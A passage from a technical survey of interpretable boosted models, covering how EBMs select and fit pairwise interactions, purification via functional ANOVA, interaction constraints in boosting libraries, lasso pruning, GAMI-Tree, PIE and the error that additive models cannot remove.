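Ideally, the program would add the best pair, refit the whole model, rank the remaining pairs again and continue until accuracy stopped improving. Lou and colleagues found this too slow for large datasets and split the fitting into two stages. The first stage fits the curves until they can't be improved further. The second freezes the curves, takes the top pairs from a single FAST ranking, and boosts those pairs on the residuals.

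An ordinary tree picks the best single cut and then looks for the next. This is a problem for pairs because, once the curves are finished, no single cut on either feature reduces the error. In the example with A and B, splitting the residuals on A leaves an average of zero on both sides, so the tree would choose its first cut more or less at random. Lou and colleagues instead search for three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate cut on the second feature on each side of it. They also try swapping the two features and keep the better tree.

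The default number of pairs in an EBM has risen steeply. According to ecosyste.ms, the library included none by default until January 2021, when the default became ten. A later version, documented on InterpretML's reference pages, included 0.9 pairs per feature. The default rose again in June 2025, and InterpretML now lists three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. A model with 20 features therefore gets 60 heatmaps for classification and 100 for regression. For regression with 11 or fewer features, the default covers every possible pair. Greenwell's caravan-insurance model, which has 77 pairs, would have 255 with today's default.

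### The 2013 experiments

Lou and colleagues tested GA2M on ten datasets, training on 80% of each and testing on the rest. Five had numerical outcomes: controlling an F16's ailerons (Delta), the activity of shared computers (CompAct), a telecommunications problem (Pole), Californian house prices (CalHousing) and the relevance of web search results (MSLR10k). The other five, including spam and the printed-letter task, had two classes. The datasets ranged from 4,601 rows to 1.2 million. The table gives root mean squared error for the numerical outcomes and the percentage of mistakes for the two-class datasets, so lower is better.

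| Dataset | Linear or logistic | Curves only | Curves and pairs | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delta | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CompAct | 7.92 | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Pole | 30.41 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| CalHousing | 7.28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| MSLR10k | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spambase | 6.22% | 5.09% | 4.78% | 4.76% |
| Gisette | 15.78% | 3.95% | 2.91% | 3.25% |
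| Magic | 17.11% | 14.85% | 13.88% | 12.45% |
| Letter | 27.54% | 17.84% | 8.62% | 6.16% |
| Physics | 30.02% | 28.83% | 28.20% | 28.48% |

Compared with the curves-only model, adding pairs cut the error by an average of 16% when predicting numbers and 19% when predicting classes, while the random forest cut it by 17% and 21%. Pairs closed about four-fifths of the gap between the curves-only model and the forest on the letters, where a single pixel statistic means little without the others, but only two-fifths on Magic. GA2M beat the forest on Pole, Gisette and Physics. Lou and colleagues attribute this to variance, because limited data cannot reliably determine the fit of an unrestricted model.

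These models used 1,000 pairs on Pole, MSLR10k, Spambase, Gisette and Physics, and every possible pair on the other five datasets, which is too many for anyone to read in full. The results therefore show how much pairs can help in principle, but not how much of the gain would remain with only twenty. The comparison also included only one full-complexity model, the random forest.

To check whether FAST's choice of pairs mattered, the researchers replaced its top 1,000 pairs with 1,000 random ones on the five larger problems. On Pole, the random pairs did nearly as well, with an error of 11.37 compared with 10.59 for FAST's pairs, but Pole has fewer than 1,200 pairs in total, so almost any 1,000 would have included the important ones. Gisette and Physics are better tests. On Gisette, random pairs reduced the error from 3.95% to 3.53%, while FAST's pairs reduced it to 2.91%. On Physics, random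 pairs made almost no difference, while FAST's pairs reduced the error from 28.83% to 28.20%.

They also ran FAST on synthetic data with known interactions. The data had ten features, one of them irrelevant, and 11 interacting pairs. With 10,000 cases, FAST ranked ten of the 11 above all other pairs. It ranked the last one, a weak interaction, below a non-interacting pair whose residuals looked just as strong. Two older methods found all 11 but took a thousand to ten thousand times as long. The slower one, Grove, needed almost a week, while FAST took about ten seconds, most of it spent fitting the curves.

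FAST needs a lot of data when there are many features. On random test functions with ten features and a million cases, it usually ranked every pair that interacted above every pair that didn't. With 100 features, it needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. About eight bins worked best, because FAST missed some kinds of interaction with fewer bins and picked up noise with more.

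Newer evidence suggests that single-feature curves and pair terms together capture most of what an unrestricted ensemble learns. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) split models fitted by the boosting library XGBoost to nine public datasets into these two kinds of terms. They left out between 0.1% and 3% of the variance of each model's output. A remainder this small can still matter when the ensemble is very accurate. On data about aircraft wings, it was 2%, while XGBoost itself left only about 5% unexplained.

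### When features are correlated

If x₁ and x₂ interact and x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂, then x₁ and x₃ will seem to interact as well. FAST scores each pair separately, so it can't distinguish the false interaction from the real one. Lou and colleagues thought this mostly harmless because the boosting stage separates them. They made the irrelevant feature in their synthetic data correlate with x₁, at 0.5 and then at 0.95, and gave the top 20 pairs to GA2M. FAST could include a false pair, but that pair's weight in the model fell quickly as boosting continued.

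That defence applies only to false pairs that are included. If the number of places is limited, a false pair can also displace a true one, as Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo and were testing their own rival method, GAMI-Tree, on simulated data with 30 features. One of their formulas had eight interacting pairs. With uncorrelated features, the EBM ranked all eight at the top. With correlations of 0.5, two of the eight were missing from its list of ten, both with 50,000 rows and with 500,000. In another formula with the same correlations, FAST missed two pairs that interacted through sine waves. A wave rises and falls several times within each quadrant, so the quadrant means are close to zero. GAMI-Tree's more flexible filter found both pairs.

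A larger problem comes from freezing the curves. In a third formula all 45 pairs among ten features interacted, and every method found all 45, so selection can't explain the differences. These are the mean squared errors on test data with 500,000 rows in all, where noise alone accounts for 0.25:

| Method | Uncorrelated features | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBM | 0.263 | 0.694 |
| GAMI-Tree, curves then pairs once | 0.261 | 0.563 |
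| GAMI-Tree, alternating repeatedly | 0.260 | 0.269 |
| XGBoost | 0.344 | 0.486 |

GAMI-Tree had the same problem as the EBM when it ran through the two stages once, but almost none when it went back to the curves after fitting the pairs. The likely reason is that the curves are fitted before any pair is available, so they include part of the pairs' effects, and a two-stage fit never corrects this. When two features tend to be high together and low together, their product is large at both ends, so a U-shaped curve for either feature can approximate part of it. A U-shaped curve for any third feature correlated with them can do the same. In one simulation, the EBM fitted a clear quadratic curve for a feature that had no effect. GAMI-Tree fitted the same curve in its first round and cancelled it in the next.

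The test was harsh, with 20 features all correlated at 0.5. When Hu and colleagues repeated it with yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had very similar accuracy. The test also used the 2022 version of EBM, with ten pairs for most of the formulas. Thirty features would now get 150 pairs in a regression, so crowding out should be rarer, but the default still fits the curves first. According to InterpretML's reference pages, users can instead have the program boost curves and pairs at the same time by listing the ones they want together, provided that both use the same number of bins.

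### Functional ANOVA and purification

Even a perfectly fitted GA2M has no unique set of pictures. A heatmap for A and B can contain anything that the curves for A and B contain, so numbers can move between them without changing any prediction. All three of these models output 4 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise:

| Version | Intercept | A = 0, A = 1 | B = 0, B = 1 | Heatmap for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
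| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in the heatmap | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| A large curve for A | 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, −4, 0 |
| Balanced | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Someone who reads only the curves would conclude from the top row that neither feature matters alone, and from the middle row that A matters a great deal and B doesn't. Lengerich and colleagues show that the names people give to interactions are no more reliable. Once the main effects are removed, the heatmaps for "A and B" and "A or B" have the same checkerboard pattern and differ only in sign, even though the names suggest different kinds of joint effect.

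Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) picks out one version. It splits a function into an average, main effects, pair interactions and so on, and gives each term only what terms with fewer features can't express. Bénard traces it to Hoeffding in 1948, who assumed independent features, and to Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007, who extended it to dependent ones. For a heatmap, this requires the weighted average along every row and column to be zero, where a cell's weight is the share of the data that falls in it.

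Purification puts a fitted model into this form. Lengerich and colleagues take the average of each row of the heatmap, subtract it from every cell in the row, and add it to the matching bin of that feature's curve. They do the same with the columns, and repeat until every row and column average is zero. Finally, they move the average of each curve into the intercept. These steps don't change the model's predictions.

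If the whole effect starts in the heatmap and all four cells are equally likely, the row for A = 0 averages 0 and the row for A = 1 averages 2. Moving these averages to the curve for A leaves 0, 0, −2, 2 in the heatmap. The columns now average −1 and 1, and moving those averages to the curve for B leaves 1, −1, −1, 1, so every row and column averages zero. Centring the curve for A then changes its values from 0 and 2 to −1 and 1 and moves 1 to the intercept, which gives the balanced version.

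Now suppose that A and B usually agree, so that the cells (0,0) and (1,1) each have a weight of 0.4 and the other two each have 0.1. The row for A = 1 averages (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 4)/0.5 = 3.2. One pass is no longer enough, because correcting the columns unbalances the rows again, but in this table each full pass leaves 36% of the imbalance. The procedure converges to an intercept of 1.6 and a heatmap of 0.4, −1.6, −1.6, 0.4. This meets the condition, since the row A = 0 gives 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 0. The sums below list the intercept, A, B and the heatmap in that order.

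| A | B | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 | 1.6 − 1 − 1 + 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 | 1.6 − 1 + 1 − 1.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 | 1.6 + 1 − 1 − 1.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.6 + 1 + 1 + 0.4 | 4 |

The function is the same in both cases, but the heatmaps differ. The interaction is equally strong everywhere with equal weights, but with correlated features it is weak in the common cells and strong in the rare ones. Its importance, measured as the average absolute contribution, drops from 1 to 0.64. The curves stay at −1 and 1 here, but in general they change too. In an example from Bénard, x₃x₄ is the product of two normally distributed features. It has no main effects if the features are independent, but at a correlation of 0.5 and unit variance, each feature has a U-shaped main effect of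 0.4(x² − 1).

A purified heatmap therefore depends on both the model and the population used to purify it. If a hospital purified another hospital's model with data from its own, different patients, the prediction for any given patient would stay the same, but the curves and heatmaps would change.

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows. They try equal weights, which give full influence to combinations that never occur; the frequencies in the training data, which are unreliable in cells with two or three cases; and a mixture of the two. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also uses the frequencies in the data. Bénard objects that the procedure requires a known distribution, which is very hard to estimate for many features at once. This objection matters most for large trees, because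 a GA2M only needs the frequencies of two features at a time.

On real data, purification sometimes changes a model's plots a lot. Lengerich and colleagues fitted an ensemble of depth-two trees to Californian house prices, and its raw heatmap of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error and showed that it came from the separate effects of latitude and longitude, both influenced by Los Angeles and San Francisco. The two-stage GA2M, unlike such ensembles, tries to keep main effects out of the pairs, and purifying a GA2M of deaths in intensive care barely changed the curve for age. But the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs, changed significantly, and its shape near a value of 50 depended on the weights. Purification also made some curves more jagged. Since it adds nothing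 to a model, the jaggedness must already have been in the heatmaps, and Lengerich and colleagues take it as a sign that the pair terms were fitting noise.

InterpretML provides this procedure as a function called *purify*. The function moves values only between a heatmap and the curves of its two features, so it can't remove the false quadratic curve that Hu and colleagues found for a third feature.

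### How many pairs a person can read

A heatmap is harder to read than a curve. A curve in a default EBM has up to 1,024 bins, but a reader can follow them along a line. A heatmap can have 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, many of them containing few or no cases.

Pairs also make the curves harder to interpret. With three pairs per feature, each feature appears in six heatmaps on average, and with five it appears in ten. To understand how a default classifier uses age, a reader has to combine the age curve with about six heatmaps, each of which also depends on another feature. A single prediction is easier to explain, because it involves only 80 numbers in a 20-feature classifier.

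Reading a model in full is realistic when it has very few features. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes an EBM that finds overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that break through the top of a thunderstorm, in satellite images. The model uses three features, so there are only three possible pairs, and the paper discusses all three heatmaps. One heatmap had patterns that looked counterintuitive, but they helped in places where the single-feature curves could not detect the cloud tops. The wind-farm paper warns that an EBM's explanations may not make sense to an expert, however transparent the model is.

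The search-ranking model built by Lou and colleagues had 1,000 pairs of features. They displayed its ten strongest curves and ten strongest pairs and judged them intelligible to experts, without testing any readers. Those ten pairs may well be clear, but a reader can't tell from them what the other 990 add up to for a particular case.

InterpretML advises choosing the number of pairs for readability, and suggests fitting more than wanted and then deleting the less important ones. According to InterpretML, 25 to 50 pairs per feature give the best accuracy on average for regression, but that is too many to interpret. Classification needs far fewer, about 3.5 per feature. The model should be purified before any pairs are deleted, because deleting an unpurified heatmap also deletes any main effect inside it.

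Users can also add terms for three features, but they have to choose them by hand, and InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* describes them as typically unnecessary. A three-way term still contributes one exact number to each prediction, but a single heatmap can't show all of it. With 20 bins per feature, a reader would need 20 heatmaps.

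## Other ways to constrain a boosted ensemble

The EBM fitting program chooses the feature or pair of features for each tree before growing it. An ordinary boosting library can produce the same kind of model if the user limits the depth of the trees or lists the features that may appear together. Other methods replace the steps in the feature curves with smoother pieces, delete terms after fitting, or keep a part of the model that can't be read separately and report its size.

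### One split per tree

The simplest option is to set the maximum depth to one in a standard library such as XGBoost. Every tree is then a stump, and the stumps for each feature add up to one curve. Unlike cyclic boosting, XGBoost searches all the features for each tree and takes the split that reduces the loss most.

In the four-row dataset used earlier, the finished curves have a height of 1 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. Rotation uses feature 2 for every other tree. Greedy selection with the same learning rate of 0.1 uses feature 1 for the first seven trees, because its remaining effect stays above 0.5 until the seventh tree is added (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). The eighth tree uses feature 2, and the two features alternate after that. A greedy model that stopped after seven trees would have no curve for feature 2.

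Greedy selection can leave out weak features, but only if boosting stops early enough. In *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024), Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues fitted depth-one XGBoost models to simulated data with ten features, five of which had no effect. Over ten runs, the models used an average of 9.9 features.

Greedy selection also handles duplicate columns differently from rotation with small steps, which splits their effect about evenly. XGBoost compares all the columns again before each tree, so two exact copies tie every time. If XGBoost always breaks ties the same way, one copy gets the whole effect and the other gets no curve. The remaining curve has its full height, but a reader can't tell from the model that the other column would have worked just as well.

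### Component-wise boosting

Statisticians use a more general version of this procedure, which Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007) describe in *Boosting Algorithms* along with their R package, mboost. In each round, the program fits a separate simple model to the pseudo-residuals for every feature, then adds only the best-fitting one to the ensemble, scaled down by the learning rate. If the simple models are stumps, this is depth-one boosting. Using straight lines instead produces a linear model, and using smoothing splines produces a GAM with smooth curves.

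Bühlmann and Hothorn recommend splines that are too stiff to fit the data well on their own. A stiff spline varies little from sample to sample, and further rounds can correct its bias.

The number of rounds determines which features the model includes. In one example, boosted models predicted body fat in 71 healthy women from nine features, such as age, hip circumference and knee breadth. After 100 rounds, the linear version used eight of the nine. By an information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, the best stopping point was 45 rounds, when the model used seven. The coefficient for knee breadth was 1.52 after 45 rounds and 1.74 after 100, so stopping early also shrinks the effects of the remaining features. With unlimited rounds, the linear version converges to an ordinary least-squares fit and no longer selects features.

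The smooth version stopped after 46 rounds and showed only slight curvature, mainly for knee breadth. The package can also fit splines to pairs of features, which adds interactions.

### Choosing which features may share a branch

Deeper trees introduce interactions between features, and some libraries let the user control which ones. According to XGBoost's *Feature Interaction Constraints*, the user lists groups of features, and features from different groups may not appear on the same branch, the path from the top of a tree to a leaf. With the groups {age, blood pressure} and {income, debt, savings}, a branch that starts with age can continue with blood pressure but not with income. If every group has only one feature, each tree uses one feature however deep it grows, and the result is a GAM. A user might also exclude a predictive interaction because regulations forbid using it.

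Suppose two groups overlap, such as {age, pressure} and {pressure, weight}. According to XGBoost's documentation, a branch that has split on age and then on pressure may next split on weight, because pressure and weight share a group. That would create an interaction among three features, which the user probably meant to prevent. In *Interaction constraints*, a request to add these constraints to LightGBM, GitHub user mayer79 quotes a stricter rule that requires one group to contain every feature on the branch, including the new one.

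An informal test by another GitHub user supports the stricter rule. The user set the outcome to the product of three features and allowed two overlapping pairs of them to interact. None of the resulting trees contained all three.

The difference affects Yang and colleagues' suggestion to list every possible pair of features and let the trees grow deeper than two levels, which should allow larger trees without adding three-way interactions. This works under the stricter rule, but under the documented rule, listing every pair would permit every combination of features. Users can check a fitted model for three-way interactions by counting the different features on each branch.

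LightGBM's constraints also apply to branches, and a developer has proposed on GitHub adding a limit for whole trees. A limit on branches is enough for readability. For example, a tree might split on age at the top, then on pressure on one side and weight on the other. The tree uses three features, but no leaf depends on more than two, so each leaf can be added to a curve or a heatmap. The Python library scikit-learn also supports such constraints, and *ENH Add interaction constraint shortcuts to HistGradientBoosting* on GitHub records the addition of shortcuts for setting them.

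### Depth-two trees rewritten as curves and heatmaps

A depth limit of two guarantees that no leaf depends on more than two features, whatever rule the library uses for groups. Yang and colleagues convert such an ensemble into a GA2M after fitting:

1. Multiply each leaf's value by the weight of its tree, and list the features on the branch that leads to it.
2. If the branch uses one feature, add the value to that feature's curve over the range that the leaf covers. If it uses two, add it to the heatmap for the pair.
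3. Purify the heatmaps and centre the curves.

The conversion is exact, whereas Bénard's split of larger XGBoost models left a small remainder.

Take a tree that first splits on age at 65. Its output is −0.2 for everyone up to that age. For older patients it is 0.6 if their blood pressure is below 100 and 0.2 otherwise. The −0.2 goes into the age curve, because its branch uses only age, and the other two values go into the heatmap. If all four combinations are equally common, purification gives the following sums, which list the intercept, age, pressure and the heatmap in that order:

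| Age | Pressure | Tree's output | Sum after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 65 | Below 100 | −0.2 | 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 |
| Up to 65 | 100 or more | −0.2 | 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 |
| Over 65 | Below 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 |
| Over 65 | 100 or more | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 |

Pressure ends up with a curve even though it had no leaf of its own. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) points out that an unpurified heatmap may also contain no interaction, since a tree may split on two features only because each has a main effect.

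Yang and colleagues can also report one number per feature for each prediction by dividing every heatmap value equally between its two features. For an older patient with low pressure, this gives 0.35 for age and 0.15 for pressure. These shares are Shapley values, which SHAP also calculates, and here they can be calculated directly from the table entries.

Fitting curves and pairs together avoids freezing the curves before any pair is considered. But each tree is still built one split at a time, which works badly for pure interactions.

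Yang and colleagues compared the approach with other models on two simulated and two real datasets. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. The first two columns show root mean squared error, where lower is better. The last two show AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

| Model | Simulated formula | Bike rentals | Simulated credit | Taiwanese credit cards |
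| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, depth 1 | 1.423 | 0.662 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Spline GAM | 1.359 | 0.662 | 0.740 | 0.773 |
| XGBoost, depth 2 | 0.509 | 0.413 | 0.754 | 0.774 |
| EBM | 0.603 | 0.417 | 0.753 | 0.774 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.753 | 0.770 |
| XGBoost, depth 5 | 0.693 | 0.395 | 0.753 | 0.775 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that depth-two ensembles can predict better than the EBM. Their results on the simulated formula support this, but on the other three datasets the differences are smaller than the variation between splits. On the simulated formula, where only one pair truly interacts, the depth-two models used almost all 45 pairs and the EBMs used about five. On the credit-card data, the depth-two models used 93 pairs on average and the EBMs used 49. Without pruning, the depth-two ensemble has more heatmaps to read and about the same accuracy.

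GAMI-Net is similar to these models but uses neural networks instead of trees. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler version, a GAM that trains a small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. GAMI-Net adds networks for pairs that FAST selects. Neural additive models are often compared with EBMs, and in the original experiments the two had similar errors, 0.562 for neural additive models and 0.557 for EBMs on Californian house prices, and 3.490 and 3.512 on credit scores. XGBoost had lower errors on both, 0.532 and 3.345. Standard networks tend to learn smooth curves, which helps explain GAMI-Net's result on the simulated formula, where the true curves are smooth. To fit sudden jumps, Agarwal and colleagues had to design a special type of unit. Networks also make it easy to predict several outcomes at once with shared curves.

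Another advantage of a standard boosting library is that it can enforce monotone effects during fitting. XGBoost can reject any split that would lower the score as income rises, so every tree is monotone in income, and so is their sum, even if income also appears in pairs. Correcting the income curve after fitting can't guarantee this. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* describes a method that chooses the pairs first, fits a monotone XGBoost model restricted to them, and then converts it. On the credit-card data, Yang and colleagues constrained all 18 features to be monotone and allowed at most 20 bins for each. The AUC of the depth-two model fell only from 0.774 to 0.772. As in an EBM, an unconstrained feature correlated with income can still lower the score as income rises.

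### Deleting terms with a lasso

Both EBMs and depth-two ensembles can have far more terms than anyone will read. The usual remedy is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of its coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, apply it to a fitted EBM. They build a dataset with one column per term, holding that term's contribution to the prediction for each case, and run the lasso on those columns. They delete the terms with a coefficient of zero and multiply each remaining curve or heatmap by its coefficient, which changes its height but not its shape. They don't allow negative coefficients, because these would turn a curve upside down.

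Yang and colleagues prune their converted ensembles in a similar way. After the lasso, they add and remove terms one at a time, based on how much each improves the predictions, and refit the coefficients without a penalty.

| Model | Terms before | Terms after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth-two XGBoost, simulated formula | 55 | 6 | Error 0.509 | Error about 0.425 |
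| Depth-two XGBoost, credit cards | 115 | 39 | AUC 0.774 | AUC 0.772 |
| EBM, progression of ALS | 379 | 19 | Error 0.265 | Almost unchanged |
| EBM, caravan insurance | 95 | 12 | AUC 0.756 | AUC 0.728 |

On the simulated formula, pruning left exactly the five curves and one pair that the formula contains, and accuracy improved. The credit-card result includes the monotone constraints. For the EBMs, Greenwell and colleagues chose the penalty strength on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, so both results are somewhat optimistic, as they acknowledge for the insurance model. Even so, the insurance model's AUC fell noticeably. The small model did no worse at the task's goal of finding buyers among the 800 most promising customers, with 134 buyers compared with 131.

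The model of ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement, shows that fewer terms do not always make a model easier to read. It began with 369 curves and ten pairs. The lasso kept only nine of the curves but all ten pairs, all of which include the time since the disease began. The lasso dropped that feature's own curve, although it had been one of the important terms, so a reader has to combine ten heatmaps to see how the time since onset affects the prediction. The heatmaps may have contained much of the feature's main effect, since Greenwell and colleagues did not purify the model first. They suggest a version of the lasso that keeps a pair only if it also keeps a curve for at least one of the pair's features.

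### Straight lines in the leaves

The trees in all these models predict a constant value in each leaf, so they can only approximate a straight line with a series of steps. GAMI-Tree, the method from Wells Fargo that did well on simulated data with correlated features, fits a straight line inside each leaf. Suppose a risk is flat up to age 50 and then rises by 0.1 a year. A tree with linear leaves can describe this exactly with one split, whereas a tree with constant leaves needs many steps to approximate it. Hu and colleagues argue that trees with linear leaves need fewer splits and overfit less. A penalty on steep slopes also limits overfitting.

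For a pair, GAMI-Tree splits on one feature and fits a curve for the other in each leaf. For example, it might fit one age curve for patients with low blood pressure and another for patients with high pressure. The same kind of tree serves as the interaction filter:

1. Fit the single-feature curves and compute the residuals.
2. For each pair, fit a tree that splits on the first feature and models the second, then another with the roles reversed. Each tree has at most two levels of splits, and the curves in its leaves can bend at three points.
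3. Score the pair by the smaller of the two errors, and keep the ten best pairs.

At each boosting step, the program updates only the feature or pair of features that reduces the error most. After fitting the pairs, it goes back to fitting the single-feature curves, then ranks all the pairs again, for up to five rounds. A pair that truly interacts can therefore enter the model later, even if a pair that doesn't interact displaced it in the first ranking.

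To save time when fitting a regression in every leaf, the program computes the necessary sums once for each bin and reuses them. With 50 features and ten million rows, a single round with 100 trees took 3.7 minutes on 20 processor threads and 5.2 minutes on ten, including about a minute to score all 1,225 feature pairs.

The gains on real data were small. Hu and colleagues predicted bike rentals with a mean squared error of 0.103, compared with 0.107 for an EBM and 0.099 for unrestricted XGBoost. On a million mortgage records, their model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.855 for the EBM and 0.857 for XGBoost. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes the same approach under the name GAMI-Lin-T.

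### Keeping a black-box remainder

Some interactions involve too many features to show in a heatmap. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) leave these to an ordinary boosted ensemble and add its output to a readable GAM. A predicted income of $150,000 might consist of $140,000 from three features in the GAM and $10,000 from the ensemble. The algorithm trains both parts together. In each round, it adjusts the GAM's spline curves, then adds one tree fitted to the whole model's remaining error. Separate penalties limit the number of curves and the size of the trees.

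Wang and colleagues use a ratio called the π-score to report how much of the model stays readable. It is the variance that the curves alone explain divided by the variance that the whole model explains. On wine-quality data, the curves explained 32.8% of the variance and the full model explained 48.1%, which gives a π-score of 68%.

The table shows the share of variance that each model left unexplained on five of their eight datasets:

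| Dataset | XGBoost | EBM | PIE | Separate spline GAM | PIE's curves alone | π-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.107 | 90% |
| Electrical grid | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 82% |
| Wine quality | 0.499 | 0.543 | 0.519 | 0.675 | 0.672 | 68% |
| Crime | 0.143 | 0.268 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.778 | 24% |
| Energy use | 0.420 | 0.653 | 0.448 | 0.833 | 0.891 | 20% |

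PIE predicted better than the EBM on all five datasets and about as well as XGBoost on most of them. On the energy-use dataset, however, four-fifths of its explanatory power came from the part of the model that can't be read.

Wang and colleagues say that the π-score is low where additive models predict badly. That fits the energy data but not the crime data, where a separate GAM left only 9% of the variance unexplained and PIE's own curves left 78%. Interactions can't account for that gap. The trees probably fitted main effects that the curves could have shown, since nothing in the method reserves those effects for the curves. PIE's curves may therefore show only part of a feature's effect.

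The π-score is also an average, so the remainder can be large for a particular person even when the score is high. It understates how much of an EBM can be read, because it counts the EBM's heatmaps as unreadable. The EBM's π-score on wine quality was 67%, almost the same as PIE's, but the remaining third consisted of heatmaps that a reader could inspect.

### The options compared

| Method | Permitted terms | Order of fitting | Sparsity | Smoothness | Software |
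| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBM | Curves and selected pairs | Curves first, then pairs | Every feature gets a curve | Fine steps, averaged over bags | InterpretML |
| Depth-one boosting | Curves only | Best feature for each tree | Weak features drop out only with early stopping | Steps | XGBoost, LightGBM |
| Interaction constraints | Any combination within the user's groups | Best permitted split | Depends on the groups | Steps | XGBoost, LightGBM, scikit-learn |
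| Depth-two boosting, converted | Curves and any pairs | Curves and pairs together | Many pairs unless pruned | Steps | XGBoost with PiML, a Python package |
| Component-wise boosting | Curves, and pairs if the user wants them | Best single-feature model in each round | Early stopping selects features | Smooth with splines | mboost |
| GAMI-Tree | Curves and selected pairs | Alternates between curves and pairs | Irrelevant features get few updates | Connected or broken straight lines | The researchers' own code |
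| Sparse EBM | A subset of an EBM's terms | EBM first, then the lasso | The lasso deletes most terms | Same as the EBM | InterpretML with a lasso package |
| PIE | Curves and an unreadable remainder | Curves, then one tree, in each round | A penalty deletes curves, but the trees can still use those features | Smooth curves, stepped remainder | The researchers' own code |

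## Mathematical results on accuracy, uncertainty and privacy

A model limited to single-feature curves and pairwise interactions can't represent every function, however much data it is trained on. When the features are independent, the error this causes has an exact formula. Other proven results cover how much a curve would change with new data, how the curves relate to SHAP values, and how to limit what a published curve reveals about any one person.

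### The error that more data cannot remove

With independent features, functional ANOVA splits the true function into terms that are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. Rahman (2013), in *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions*, uses this to find the best approximation whose terms each involve at most a given number of features. By squared error, the best choice is to keep every term up to that size and drop the rest. If the outcomes also contain noise, then with unlimited data

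error of the best additive model = noise variance + variance of the omitted interactions

The error of any rival additive model is the sum of the omitted interactions and the difference between the best additive model and the rival. That difference contains only main effects, which are uncorrelated with the interactions, so the mean squared error is the sum of the mean squares of the two parts. The rival therefore can't do better than the best model.

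In the earlier example, the four combinations of A and B are equally likely, and the output is 4 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The average is 1 and the variance is 16/4 − 1 = 3. Each centred curve takes the values −1 and 1, so its variance is 1. The heatmap also has a variance of 1. The two curves together capture 2 of the 3 units of variance, and the remaining unit equals the additive model's squared error, which was 1 in every row.

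| Function of independent features | Total variance | Captured by curves | Added by pairs | Left for triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 if A and B are both 1, otherwise 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 if A, B and C are all 1, otherwise 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Product of three features, each −1 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, knowing two of the features doesn't help predict the product, because the third makes it 1 or −1 equally often. The best model with curves and pairs therefore predicts zero for every case. This is an instance of a theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) that products of different sets of such features are uncorrelated.

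Bénard found that single-feature curves and pairwise terms reproduced all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance of XGBoost models. This may suggest that functions such as a pure three-way product are rare in practice, but XGBoost could also miss such a product, since no single split reduces the error.

The best curves average over the other features. An alternative is to vary one feature at a time while holding the others at one reference patient's values. Rahman proves that if the reference point is chosen at random, the expected error is at least four times as large as with averaging for curves alone, and at least eight times as large for curves and pairs. In the example with A and B, the error is exactly four times as large for each of the four possible reference combinations.

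When features are correlated, the variances of the separate contributions no longer add up to the total variance, as *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) points out. If A and B agree in 80% of cases, the total variance is 3.84. Each curve still has a variance of 1, but the two tend to rise together, so their sum has a variance of 3.2. The heatmap accounts for the other 0.64. The additive model therefore misses 17% of the variance instead of 33%.

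With more features, the curve of a third feature can also absorb part of an omitted pair, as with the false quadratic curve that Hu and colleagues found, so the variance of the omitted terms is only an upper limit on the loss.

### Why a restricted model can still win

A model fitted to a limited sample also has estimation error, which is usually larger for more flexible models because they fit more of the noise. A least-squares fit with k free parameters adds an error of about kσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of cases.

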